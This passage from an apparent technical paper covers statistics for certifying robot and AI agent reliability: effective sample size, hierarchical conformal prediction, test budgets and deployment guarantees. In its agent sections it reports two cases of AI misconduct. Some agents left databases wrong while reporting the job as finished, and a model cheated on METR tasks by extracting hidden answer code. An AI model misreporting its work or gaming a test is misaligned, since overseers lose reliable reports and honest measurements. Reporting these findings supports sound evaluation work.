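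This mistake is well known in other sciences. Hurlbert called it "sacrificial pseudoreplication", and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values of language models, uses the term when justifying its unit of analysis. In robotics, *Memory Without Curation* (2026) adds up successes and failures across a benchmark's tasks and computes one distribution for the success rate from the totals. It notes that this treats outcomes from different tasks as exchangeable rather than strictly independent and identically distributed. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) estimates its uncertainty by resampling individual episodes from the pooled outcomes.

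Such intervals can be reasonable if the claim concerns only the tasks in the benchmark. They tend to be slightly too wide, because they count differences between tasks as noise even though a rerun would use the same tasks. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) avoids this by computing the variance within each task, and states that its interval describes repeated runs of a fixed benchmark. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, the variation between reruns, from data noise, the variation from the choice of questions. A claim about a new task has to allow for both, and the pooled interval can then be much too narrow.

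Episodes can depend on one another even within a known task. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, doesn't reset the scene between jobs, so each job starts from the state that earlier jobs left behind. It recommends either treating a whole run as one observation or modelling the dependence between jobs. Treating runs as single observations works for any kind of dependence between the jobs in a run, as long as the runs are independent of one another.

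### Effective sample size

To find out how much the repeats are worth, consider the average score $\bar G$ over $n$ tasks with $m$ episodes each. Write $\sigma^2$ for the variance of a single episode score in a random task. By the law of total variance, $\rho\sigma^2$ of it comes from differences between tasks and $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$ from chance within them. Averaging $m$ episodes in one task divides only the second part by $m$, while averaging over $n$ independent tasks divides both parts by $n$. Therefore

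$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar G)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\Big)=\frac{\sigma^2}{nm}\big(1+(m-1)\rho\big).$$

If all $nm$ episodes were independent, the variance would be $\sigma^2/(nm)$. The remaining factor, $1+(m-1)\rho$, is the design effect, which survey statisticians have used since Leslie Kish's work in the 1960s. Dividing the number of episodes by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent episodes that would estimate the average equally well:

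$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With 50 tasks, 20 episodes per task and $\rho=0.2$, the design effect is 4.8, so the 1,000 episodes give about as much information as 208 independent ones. A standard error that treated all 1,000 as independent would be too small by a factor of 2.2. The table shows the effective sample size from 50 tasks for other values.

| Within-task correlation | 1 episode per task | 5 | 20 | 100 | Limit |
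|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 | 208 | 513 | 840 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 139 | 208 | 240 | 250 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 66 | 70 | 71 | 71 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The limit is $n/\rho$. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) derives the same limit for repeated ratings of a single item, which are never worth more than $1/\rho$ independent ratings. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes $\rho$ one third. A second answer to each question then cuts the variance of the average by a third, and unlimited answers cut it by only two thirds.

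If the number of episodes differs between tasks, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) recommends setting $m$ to the average as a reasonable approximation.

A tester should not compute a certificate by estimating $\rho$ from the test and entering $n_{\text{eff}}$ into Clopper–Pearson. In the earlier example with 1,000 successes, the scores don't vary, so they provide no estimate of $\rho$. Clustered standard errors, which Miller recommends for related questions, also estimate the dependence from the observed scores, so they are zero after a perfect record. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds more generally that intervals based on the normal approximation, including those that use clustered standard errors, are unreliable in small evaluations. The effective sample size is still useful for planning a test if earlier results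 give a rough value of $\rho$.

### How large the correlation is in practice

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured $\rho$ for AI agents by running most of them 64 times on each question. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools, $\rho$ ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty level. On FRAMES, which tests research across several documents, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.71. At these values, most of the benefit of repetition comes from the first few runs.

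Mustahsan and colleagues interpret a high $\rho$ as good reliability, because the agent gives similar results on repeated attempts at the same question. But a high $\rho$ also means that each repeat adds little information, so repeats do little to reduce the number of questions a test needs. They also recommend a standard error that divides by the total number of runs as if all runs were independent. For estimating performance on new questions, with 64 runs per question and the values of $\rho$ measured on GAIA, this standard error would be too small by a factor of 4.5 to 7. A later formula in the paper correctly separates the variance between questions from the variance between runs of the same question.

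The correlation can be even higher when the "episodes" are variants of one problem. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), language models choose maintenance actions for industrial equipment, and each rule generates about 45 questions. The average $\rho$ is 0.90, so the design effect is about 40 and the whole benchmark is equivalent to roughly 130 independent questions. For a model that answers 75% correctly, accounting for this correlation increases the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

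Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested confidence intervals on benchmarks with this structure. One experiment gave a small language model 100 school mathematics problems, each made by filling in a template with new names and numbers. Here a template corresponds to a task and a problem to an episode, and $\rho$ was 0.74. When the 100 problems came from 100 templates, nominal 95% intervals calculated by assuming independence contained the true score 99% of the time. When they came from ten templates with ten problems each, the intervals were equally wide but contained the true score only 51% of the time.

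Estimating the dependence from the ten templates helped only partly. Intervals based on resampling whole templates contained the true score 85% of the time, still well below 95%. Qiu did better by taking $\rho$ from a separate set of questions and widening the intervals by the square root of the design effect. Coverage was then between 93% and 98% in the tests with repeated templates.

Coding problems from the same software repository were less similar, with a typical $\rho$ of only about 0.03. Across AI systems, the middle 90% of values ranged from 0.007 to 0.073, so a value from earlier systems can be used to plan the next test but can't support a guarantee about a new system.

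### Bounds on per-task averages

An episodic guarantee can use several episodes from each task if the tester summarises them in one score per task. Hoeffding's bound and the empirical Bernstein bound can then be applied, because they accept any independent scores in a known range. Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that an episodic guarantee can use only one episode per task, which makes it "inherently sample inefficient", because episodes from the same task are dependent and the standard bounds require independent scores. Their conclusion is correct for Clopper–Pearson, which needs independent successes and failures.

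Let $X_i$ be the share of the episodes in task $i$ that score at least $t$. Each $X_i$ lies between 0 and 1, and the $X_i$ are independent because the tester drew the tasks independently. The expected value of $X_i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X_i]=\Pr(G\ge t),$$

which is exactly the probability in an episodic guarantee. A lower bound on the mean of the $X_i$ is therefore a valid episodic guarantee that uses every episode. Badithela and colleagues already define their problem in a way that permits this, since they allow any score between 0 and 1 for each environment.

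The bound remains valid with several episodes per task, but the extra episodes don't necessarily improve it. Hoeffding's margin depends on the number of tasks but not on $m$, the number of episodes per task. With 50 tasks and 95% confidence, the margin is 17.3 percentage points for any $m$. In the worst case for this bound, every task's average is either 0 or 1, so repeating episodes adds no information.

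The empirical Bernstein bound uses the observed variance of the averages, which falls towards $\rho\sigma^2$ as $m$ grows. The following lower bounds are for 1,000 tasks with an average success rate of 90%, at 95% confidence. The averages are over 20 episodes per task, and their sample variance is set to its expected value.

| Method | $\rho=0$ | $\rho=0.2$ | $\rho=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson, one episode per task | 88.3% | 88.3% | 88.3% |
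| Hoeffding, per-task averages | 86.1% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| Empirical Bernstein, per-task averages | 88.6% | 87.9% | 86.6% |

At $\rho=0.2$, Clopper–Pearson gives a better bound from one of every 20 episodes than empirical Bernstein gives from all of them. The averages contain more information than the single episodes, since a normal approximation would put the bound at 89.2%, though without a finite-sample guarantee. But the empirical Bernstein bound's conservatism outweighs the benefit of their lower variance. With 10,000 tasks, it matches Clopper–Pearson at $\rho=0.2$ and is tighter for smaller correlations. With only 50 tasks, its last term alone is 17.6 points, so it is always worse than Hoeffding's bound.

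Using several episodes per task compares more favourably for the average of graded scores, to which Clopper–Pearson doesn't apply. The alternative is then an empirical Bernstein bound on single scores, and averaging several episodes in each task usually reduces the variance that enters the bound.

When every episode succeeds, no method can gain anything from running more than one episode per task. Suppose a method certified 96% after a perfect record on 50 tasks. A policy that always succeeds in 95% of tasks and always fails in the rest would produce such a record in $0.95^{50}$, or 7.7%, of tests, and the certificate would be false each time. The same argument rules out certifying any figure above 94.2%, the bound from counting tasks. Schnitzer and colleagues are therefore right about perfect records, which testers would most like to use for safety claims, but the restriction to one episode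 per task is not a general rule.

### Choosing a threshold from grouped scores

When the customer specifies the tolerated failure share $\alpha$ instead of a threshold, the conformal rank rule described earlier uses one score per task. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) extends the rule to groups with several observations each, such as repeated measurements from each patient. It constructs an interval for one observation from a new group. For a policy, the group is a task, the observation is an episode score, and only the lower end of the interval matters.

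Their simplest method, single subsampling, picks one episode at random from each task and applies the ordinary rank rule to the selected scores. The marginal guarantee of $1-\alpha$ still holds, but two testers with the same data can obtain different thresholds. In one simulation with 100 groups of 100 observations, the upper end of the interval varied between 1.6 and 3.6, depending only on which observations the method picked.

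Repeated subsampling reduces this variation by combining many random selections. For each possible new score, it computes a p-value in each selection, which measures how unusual that score would be, and averages the p-values. In the same simulation, the upper end then stayed between 2.4 and 2.7. Dunn and colleagues could guarantee coverage of only $1-2\alpha$ for this method, because an average of valid p-values is only guaranteed to be valid after it is doubled. In their simulations, the actual coverage was close to $1-\alpha$ or higher.

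Pooling distributions uses all the scores. The tester computes the distribution of scores within each task, averages these distributions with equal weight and takes the required percentile of the result. If every task has the same number of episodes, this is the percentile of all the scores together. Pooling therefore gives a sensible estimate of the threshold. The mistake in the earlier example was to compute the estimate's precision as if there were 1,000 independent episodes. Dunn and colleagues proved that the coverage approaches $1-\alpha$ as the number of groups (here, tasks) grows, if the scores have a continuous distribution.

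They also tried a "double conformal" method, which first finds an interval within each group and then combines the intervals across groups. It is valid when the groups have equal sizes, but splitting the error probability between the two steps makes the intervals much wider than necessary. Its nominal 90% intervals covered almost every new observation. With 200 or more groups, their average width was between 7.8 and 8.6, compared with about 4.7 for an ideal interval in that simulation.

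Dunn and colleagues preferred pooled distributions when approximate coverage is acceptable, because they gave the narrowest intervals. But with about 35 groups or fewer, these intervals covered new observations less often than the nominal 90%. For a finite-sample guarantee, they recommended repeated subsampling.

### Hierarchical conformal prediction

Lee and colleagues, whose second-moment guarantee came up earlier, found a way to use all the scores with a finite-sample guarantee of $1-\alpha$. Their method, hierarchical conformal prediction, gives each of the $n$ tasks a total weight of $1/(n+1)$ and divides it equally among that task's episodes. The remaining $1/(n+1)$ stands for the new task, whose scores are unknown, and the method assumes the worst by placing this weight below every possible threshold. With $\hat F_i(t)$ for the share of episodes in task $i$ that score below $t$, the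 tester uses the highest test score $t$ for which

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Big(1+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat F_i(t)\Big)\le\alpha .$$

With one episode per task, this is the ordinary rank rule. For 50 tasks with 20 episodes each and $\alpha=0.05$, the sum may be at most 1.55, so up to 31 of the 1,000 scores may lie below the threshold, which is therefore the 32nd-lowest score. A tester who wrongly treated the 1,000 scores as independent and applied the ordinary rule would use the 50th-lowest.

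The guarantee requires hierarchical exchangeability, which means neither the order of the tasks nor the order of the episodes within a task carries information. Tasks may have different numbers of episodes, and the weights prevent a task with 1,000 episodes from dominating one with five. But the tester cannot use the scores to decide when to stop. If they ran each task until its first failure, for example, the last episode would always be a failure, so the order would matter.

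Lee and colleagues used the same framework to improve two of the earlier results. They proved that repeated subsampling is equivalent to applying their method to a resampled version of the data, which raises the guarantee for repeated subsampling from $1-2\alpha$ to $1-\alpha$ under hierarchical exchangeability. They also showed that pooled distributions have coverage of at least $1-\alpha-(1-\alpha)/(n+1)$, which is 93.1% for $n=50$ tasks and $\alpha=0.05$.

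They ran simulations with a target coverage of 80%, using half of the groups to fit a regression model and the other half to set the width of the intervals. The results below are averages over 500 trials.

| Method | Coverage, 10 groups of 2 | Width | Coverage, 50 groups of 5 | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical conformal | 85.5% | 5.42 | 81.3% | 3.84 |
| Pooled distributions | 76.6% | 4.36 | 79.5% | 3.69 |
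| Single subsampling | 81.8% | 4.82 | 80.5% | 3.85 |
| Double conformal | 89.4% | 5.75 | 96.3% | 6.34 |

The group numbers in the table determine the widths. With 50 groups, hierarchical conformal prediction and single subsampling had almost the same average width. Using all the data made coverage more consistent between trials, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points for the hierarchical method and nearly 6 for single subsampling.

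With few tasks, the weight for the unknown task makes the hierarchical method very conservative, as Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*. For $\alpha=0.05$ and 18 tasks, that weight is 1/19, which exceeds 5%, so the method gives no threshold no matter how many episodes each task has. With 19 tasks of 20 episodes, the extra episodes make the hierarchical threshold worse, because the method must use the lowest of all 380 scores. Single subsampling has the same 95% guarantee but uses the lowest of 19 randomly chosen scores, which can't be lower and will usually be higher.

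All these guarantees are marginal. Single subsampling produces independent scores, so a tester who needs a stated confidence can still apply the stricter rank rule for confidence to them unchanged. If the customer chooses $t$ before the test, the bounds on per-task averages also provide a stated confidence.

### Dividing a testing budget

How many episodes to run per task depends on the resources needed to add a new task. If the only limit is the total number of episodes, a tester who wants to estimate the average should run one episode in each of as many tasks as possible. Mustahsan and colleagues illustrate this with an example of 400 episodes in which differences between tasks account for five sixths of the variance. Running four episodes in each of 100 tasks gives a standard error 68% lower than running 40 episodes in each of 10 tasks.

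In robotics a new task may require new objects or a different room. Suppose that setting up a task costs $c_1$, each episode costs $c_2$ and the budget is $C$. The tester can then afford $n=C/(c_1+mc_2)$ tasks, and the variance of the average score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar G)=\frac{\sigma^2}{C}\,(c_1+mc_2)\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\Big).$$

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on $m$. One is $mc_2\rho$, which grows with $m$, and the other is $c_1(1-\rho)/m$, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of episodes per task is

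$$m^*=\sqrt{\frac{c_1}{c_2}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}} .$$

The tester rounds this to a whole number and uses at least one episode per task. The budget doesn't appear in the formula, so a tester with more money should add tasks rather than episodes per task.

For example, suppose a robot task takes 50 minutes to set up, each episode takes 2 minutes and $\rho=0.2$. The formula gives $\sqrt{25\times4}=10$ episodes per task. The table shows what 100 hours of testing would achieve. The last three columns give the values certified at 95% confidence if no episode fails. The task-level figures use the batch method from the previous section.

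| Episodes per task | Tasks | Effective sample size | Success rate of next episode | Share of tasks with $p\ge90\%$ | Share of tasks with $p\ge99\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 115 | 97.4% | 74.3% | 0% |
| 5 | 100 | 278 | 97.0% | 92.8% | 39.8% |
| 10 | 85 | 304 | 96.5% | 94.7% | 63.8% |
| 20 | 66 | 275 | 95.6% | 94.9% | 75.6% |
| 50 | 40 | 185 | 92.8% | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| 100 | 24 | 115 | 88.3% | 88.3% | 81.5% |

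The effective sample size changes little near its peak. Using half or twice the best number of episodes per task reduces it by about a tenth, so a rough value of $\rho$ is good enough for planning. This best number gives the most precise estimate of the average, but one episode per task is best for certifying the next episode after a perfect record, because that certificate depends only on the number of tasks.

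Task-level certificates need more episodes because the tester has to tell good tasks from bad ones. The best row of the table has 20 episodes per task at a threshold of 90%, and 50 at 99%. These numbers are for policies that never fail in the test. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot policies, runs ten episodes per task. It warns that with ten episodes, a success rate near 90% in a single task has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. It recommends at least 100 episodes for conclusions about individual tasks, though the average over its many tasks is much more precise.

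Researchers in finance have studied the same division under the name "nested simulation". They simulate many market scenarios and, within each, many outcomes for a portfolio, to estimate how often its expected loss exceeds a limit. Scenarios correspond to tasks and outcomes to episodes, so this is the same problem as estimating a safety level. *Sample Recycling for Nested Simulation with Application in Portfolio Risk Measurement* (2022) reports Gordy and Juneja's standard result that, under some assumptions, the number of scenarios should grow as the two-thirds power of the total number of simulations, and the number of outcomes per scenario as the cube root. With 1,000 times as many episodes in total, a tester would therefore use 100 times as many tasks and 10 times as many episodes in each. The typical error would fall by a factor of 10, compared with about 32 for an estimate of the average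 score.

Testers can often do better by running more episodes in the tasks whose success rates are close to the threshold. *Efficient Nested Simulation Experiment Design via the Likelihood Ratio Method* (2020) describes an algorithm by Broadie and colleagues that always gives the next run to the scenario whose estimated mean is closest to the threshold, relative to its uncertainty. This works well for estimating a safety level, but it would make the number of episodes in a task depend on the scores. The ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound would therefore be invalid for a certificate, and the tester would need a confidence sequence for each task.

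## Which guarantee suits which deployment

The right number of episodes per task depends on which guarantee the user needs, and that depends on how they will use the policy. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend episodic guarantees for one-shot use, such as a medical decision, and task-level guarantees for sustained use, such as a robot working in a new warehouse. Their argument has five premises:

1. A one-shot user gets a single episode in a single task, so only the outcome of that episode matters to them.
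2. In some one-shot uses even one failure is unacceptable, and an episodic guarantee meets this need.
3. A user who stays in one task runs many episodes there, so luck averages out and long-run performance is what counts.
4. Such a user can tolerate an occasional failure, because someone can fix it.
5. Requirements on single episodes can therefore be too conservative for sustained use.

The recommendation is a good default, but several of these premises fail in realistic deployments.

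### One-shot use

Suppose a hospital uses a policy to choose treatments. Each patient is a task, because patients respond differently, and the one treatment each patient receives is the episode. Since patients are treated only once, the right quantity for them is $\Pr(G\ge t)$ rather than the average outcome over many treatments.

However, an episodic guarantee does not rule out failures. If the policy succeeds with probability 99% and the hospital treats 1,000 patients, it should expect 10 failures. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of no failures is about 1 in 23,000. Schnitzer and colleagues describe requirements on single episodes as worst-case, but their guarantee allows a small share of episodes to score below $t$ and puts no limit on how low they can score.

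The hospital could instead ask for a 95% chance that all 1,000 treatments succeed. This requires a failure rate of at most about 1 in 19,500. Certifying that rate with 95% confidence would take about 58,400 patients without a failure, compared with 299 for a success rate of 99%. A simulator might supply that many patients, but a clinic probably could not. If even one failure is unacceptable, the hospital needs a safeguard other than testing, such as a doctor who approves every decision.

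### Sustained use and irreversible failure

The customer chooses how conservative an episodic guarantee is. A warehouse owner who can tolerate one failed job in twenty can set $\alpha$ to 5%. However, robots like policy A and policy B can both meet this requirement. Staff can work around occasional failures, but not a robot that never works. Only a task-level guarantee can distinguish these two cases, which is a better reason to prefer it for sustained use than the conservatism of episodic guarantees.

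The case for averaging also assumes that the robot can carry on after a failure. If a failure destroys the robot or injures someone, the user cares about the chance of completing all $k$ episodes without one. In a task with success rate $p$ this is $p^k$:

| Success rate per episode | 100 episodes | 1,000 episodes | 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
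| 99.999% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A robot with a 99.9% success rate per job meets a task-level requirement of 99%, but it has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 jobs without a failure. If a failure is final and nobody replaces the robot, it will complete 63% of those jobs on average.

In such cases the tester should certify survival directly, by drawing fresh tasks, running $k$ consecutive episodes in each, and counting a task as a success if no episode ends in an irreversible failure. With $k=1{,}000$, a perfect record in 29 tasks, or 29,000 episodes, is enough to claim with 95% confidence that a robot has at least a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 episodes in a new task. About 28,400 successful episodes, each in a different task, would support the same claim, because the chance of $k$ successes in a row is never below the $k$-th power of the average success rate. The two methods need almost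 the same number of episodes, so the choice depends mainly on how hard it is to set up new tasks.

The survival test has another advantage if episodes affect one another. A joint that wears out after 600 jobs would never fail in a test that resets the robot after each job. The survival test would detect the problem, provided the tester makes only the repairs and resets that the user would make.

Many deployments have both harmless and serious failures, and certifying each kind separately is usually more informative than certifying the average of a single score, such as the cost of each episode. For example, a tester could certify that at most 5% of episodes drop a parcel and at most 0.01% injure someone. At 95% confidence, the injury claim alone requires about 30,000 episodes without an injury. An average cost is hard to bound when disasters are rare. If a dropped parcel costs €10 and an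 injury €1 million, Hoeffding's margin after 1,000 episodes is about €38,700 per episode at the same confidence.

### Who bears the failures

Suppose a company runs policy B in 200 warehouses. The policy will fail completely in about 20 of them, usually between 12 and 28. The company can plan for roughly 90% of the output it would get if every site worked, and it can find the bad sites within a day and send people there instead. It therefore makes sense for this company to certify average performance over all tasks. Someone who owns a single warehouse has nothing to average over, and needs to know the chance that the policy will fail completely there.

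A contract can move this risk from the owner to the company. The company could promise a refund to every site where the success rate stays below $B$. Under a task-level guarantee that at least 95% of sites reach $B$, the company should expect to refund at most 5% of sites. A refund can make up for lost output, but not for harm to a patient's health.

In the medical example, outcomes may depend more on the hospital's equipment and records than on the patient. The hospital is then the natural task, and its patients are episodes. Suppose the policy always fails in 1% of hospitals and always works in the rest. A patient at a randomly chosen hospital has a 99% chance of success, so the episodic guarantee holds. But if 100 hospitals treat 1,000 patients each, the expected number of failures is 1,000, and any failures will all occur in the hospitals where the policy doesn't work, typically one or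 two. The deployment is one-shot use for the patient and sustained use for the hospital, so a regulator responsible for both should ask for both the episodic and the task-level guarantee.

### Trying the policy in the new task first

Both guarantees describe a task that the user knows nothing about, but the user can often run a supervised trial before relying on the policy. One trial episode is enough to show whether policy B works on the task. The user learns nothing new from a trial of policy A, because its success rate is the same on every task.

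When failures in a trial are harmless and episodes are easy to run, testing only in the new task is often enough. If the first 59 episodes all succeed, the user can claim with 95% confidence that the success rate in this task is at least 95%. If the first 299 all succeed, the user can claim at least 99% with the same confidence. This claim is about the user's own task, not an average over tasks, and it holds even if that task is unlike any the vendor tested. The vendor's task-level certificate still helps the user decide whether to install the robot for a trial.

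An operator who runs trials at many sites risks deploying the policy at sites that passed only by luck. If the success rate is slightly below 95% at all of 100 sites, up to five of them could still pass the test.

Sometimes the user can run only a handful of trial episodes. Mallick and colleagues developed generalized hierarchical conformal prediction for this situation. The hierarchical method from the previous section predicts only the first score in a new task, so it cannot use scores the user already has from that task. Adding the new task to the reference data would break the required symmetry, because the new task has only $o$ episodes so far, while each reference task has a complete set. Mallick and colleagues' method restores the symmetry as follows.

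1. The tester selects reference tasks with more than $o$ episodes and picks one of them at random as a "donor". They treat the new task as if it will eventually have as many episodes as the donor, and remove the donor from the data.
2. They use the reference tasks that they did not select to train a general predictor of scores.
3. In each remaining selected task and in the new one, they average the scores of the first $\lfloor o/2\rfloor$ episodes and move the general prediction towards this average.
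4. They measure the prediction errors in the other episodes and weight them as in the older method. Only those episodes of the new task that haven't happened yet count as infinitely large errors.
5. The $1-\alpha$ quantile of these weighted errors is the margin around the prediction for the next episode.

A user who needs only a lower limit can define the error as the amount by which the score falls short of the prediction. The method gives a finite margin if the weight on the missing episodes is at most $\alpha$. With $s$ selected tasks, including the donor, and $N$ episodes in the donor, the condition is

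$$\frac{1}{s}\cdot\frac{N-o}{N-\lfloor o/2\rfloor}\ \le\ \alpha .$$

For $s=10$, $N=21$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the left-hand side is 0.1 with no local episodes and falls to 0.05 at $o=14$. With fewer than 14 local episodes, the user gets no usable limit. With more reference tasks, they would need fewer local episodes.

Mallick and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with 20 reference groups of 21 observations each and a target coverage of 90%. The older hierarchical method gave intervals with an average width of 33.5. The new method reduced this to 27.5 with five local observations and 13.6 with twenty, with coverage between 89% and 93%. Most of the improvement came from adjusting the prediction to the new group. Without that step, the average width with twenty local observations was 26.7.

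They also predicted the incomes of recent immigrants in areas of California, using 20 other areas as reference data. The older method's intervals were about \$531,000 wide on average. The new method's were \$316,000 wide with five local observations, and \$175,000 wide with twenty, when they covered 94% of incomes. A conformal method that used only the local data gave intervals averaging \$211,000 wide with twenty observations, and infinite intervals for every smaller sample they tried.

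The guarantee is marginal, so the error rate in a particular bad task can be higher than $\alpha$. The method also assumes that the number of episodes in a reference task is unrelated to how the policy performs there. A tester who stops early in tasks that go badly violates this assumption. The method is most useful for graded scores. If each episode either succeeds or fails, the only informative prediction is that the next one will succeed, and a few trial runs rarely justify that prediction. A user who can safely run 59 or more episodes can use a local test, which is simpler and gives a stronger guarantee about their own task.

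### Language-model agents on repeated tasks

A language-model agent is a language model that acts through software tools. Each request, together with the files and databases the agent can use, is a task, and each attempt at it is an episode. Attempts differ because the model's output is partly random.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* tested agents on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Each agent attempted every task 20 times, talking to a simulated customer and starting from the same database each time. An attempt succeeded only if the final database was correct, the agent had made no unwanted changes and, for some tasks, the final reply met certain requirements. An agent running on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of attempts, and it succeeded in all 20 attempts on 47.53% of tasks. For Kimi-K3, a model with publicly available weights, the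 figures were 57.37% and 17.60%.

The headline figure of 66.50% is episodic, because it estimates the chance that one attempt at a random task succeeds. The 47.53% is closer to a task-level figure, since all 20 attempts share a task. But it estimates the chance that all 20 succeed, which is not a safety level. A policy that succeeds in 95% of its attempts at a task is one most people would call reliable, yet it has only a 36% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row.

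One can nevertheless derive limits on the safety level. Write $q$ for the probability that all 20 attempts at a random task succeed. Tasks with a success rate below $B$ have a chance of less than $B^{20}$ of producing such a run, so

$$S(B)\ \ge\ \frac{q-B^{20}}{1-B^{20}} .$$

For $B=90\%$, this gives at least 40% of tasks for Opus 5 and at least 6% for Kimi-K3. The average success rates alone give no information at this threshold. These are estimates for tasks like those in the benchmark, and a certificate would also need a confidence bound on $q$. The two models differ by 9 percentage points on single attempts but by 30 on unbroken runs, so a company choosing a model to automate a recurring job would miss most of the difference by comparing only average success rates.

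The all-success figure becomes stricter as the number of attempts increases. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports the share of tasks in which all three attempts succeed and interprets it as reliability. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) likewise calls a task "consistently solved" if every repeated run succeeds. An agent with an 80% success rate on a task succeeds on every attempt 51% of the time with three attempts, 41% with the four used in *WRIT* (2026), a study of training data for agents, and 1% with twenty. All-success figures from benchmarks with different numbers of attempts are therefore not comparable.

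*Bank-World* (2026) avoids some of this ambiguity by reporting how many of its 25 banking tasks each agent completed in none, some or all of eight attempts. In one setup, a Gemini-based agent completed 19 tasks at least once, but none in all eight attempts. An Opus-based agent completed only 17 tasks at least once, but completed six of them in all eight attempts. *Bank-World* notes that such figures predict future attempts only if attempts at the same task are independent and have the same chance of success.

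A small number of attempts also limits what one can conclude from failures. Milletarì and Kundu point out that a task with no observed successes may still have a success rate above zero. After eight failures in eight attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is 31%.

The chance of at least one success in several attempts is most relevant to a user who can retry safely. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.70% of attempts, and in at least one of 20 attempts on 89.35% of tasks. But the benchmark restored the database before every attempt, whereas a real company would have to recognise each failure and undo its effects before trying again. Averaged over models, about 10% of failures came from agents that successfully changed the database but left it in the wrong state, sometimes while reporting that they had finished the job. If such a change is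 a payment to the wrong person, the user cannot rely on retries and needs a bound on how often it happens.

Averages over different kinds of work can also mislead individual users. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's coding agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In a separate breakdown by type of work, agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. The overall rate is useful to a manager whose team does many kinds of work, but an engineer who only writes serving code should expect the 25% rate.

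### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, summarises an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people attempt most of the tasks to establish how long each takes. METR then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human completion time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

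This is an episodic figure because it estimates the chance that one run succeeds, averaged over tasks of a given length. It does not determine how many of those tasks the agent can complete reliably. In METR's example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

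A user with one task of this length can therefore learn a lot from a single run. Suppose the agent always succeeds on a third of tasks, never succeeds on another third, and averages a 50% success rate on the rest. After one success, a second run on the same task has at least an 83% chance of succeeding. After one failure, it has at most a 17% chance. The chance of at least one success in three attempts at a task cannot exceed 67%, because the agent never succeeds on a third of tasks. Treating every run as an independent coin toss would put that chance at 87.5%.

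METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is episodic for the same reason. It does not report a 99% horizon, because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Time horizons are therefore poorly suited to deployments where failures are serious. They also depend on what counts as a success. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it found that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer.

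METR published its latest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If this refers to the 50% horizon, a user who gives the agent one such project should expect about an even chance of success, and the figure does not guarantee that a second attempt will work if the first one fails.

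It also matters which tasks the average covers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes more open-ended work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its researchers to score, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. A research group that wants an agent for this kind of work should base its decision on that result, however long the agent's time horizon is on tasks that a program can check.

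## Conditions under which either guarantee fails

Both the episodic and the task-level guarantees assume that tested and future tasks are independent draws from the same distribution $D$. They also assume that the policy stays the same after the test, and that the tester chose the policy and the threshold without looking at the results.

### Tasks that do not represent deployment

Results from hand-picked tasks do not extend to new ones, so they support neither guarantee. Such tasks can be too easy. According to *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), the test conditions in the robot benchmark LIBERO resemble the training conditions too closely to show how well a policy generalises. Hand-picked tasks can also be too hard. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) describes a method that searches for the conditions under which an industrial control policy starts to fail. This search is good for finding weaknesses, but the resulting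 sample contains a far larger share of rare conditions than the policy will meet in use. The method therefore calibrates its certificate on a separate distribution of operating conditions, which the deployment contract specifies.

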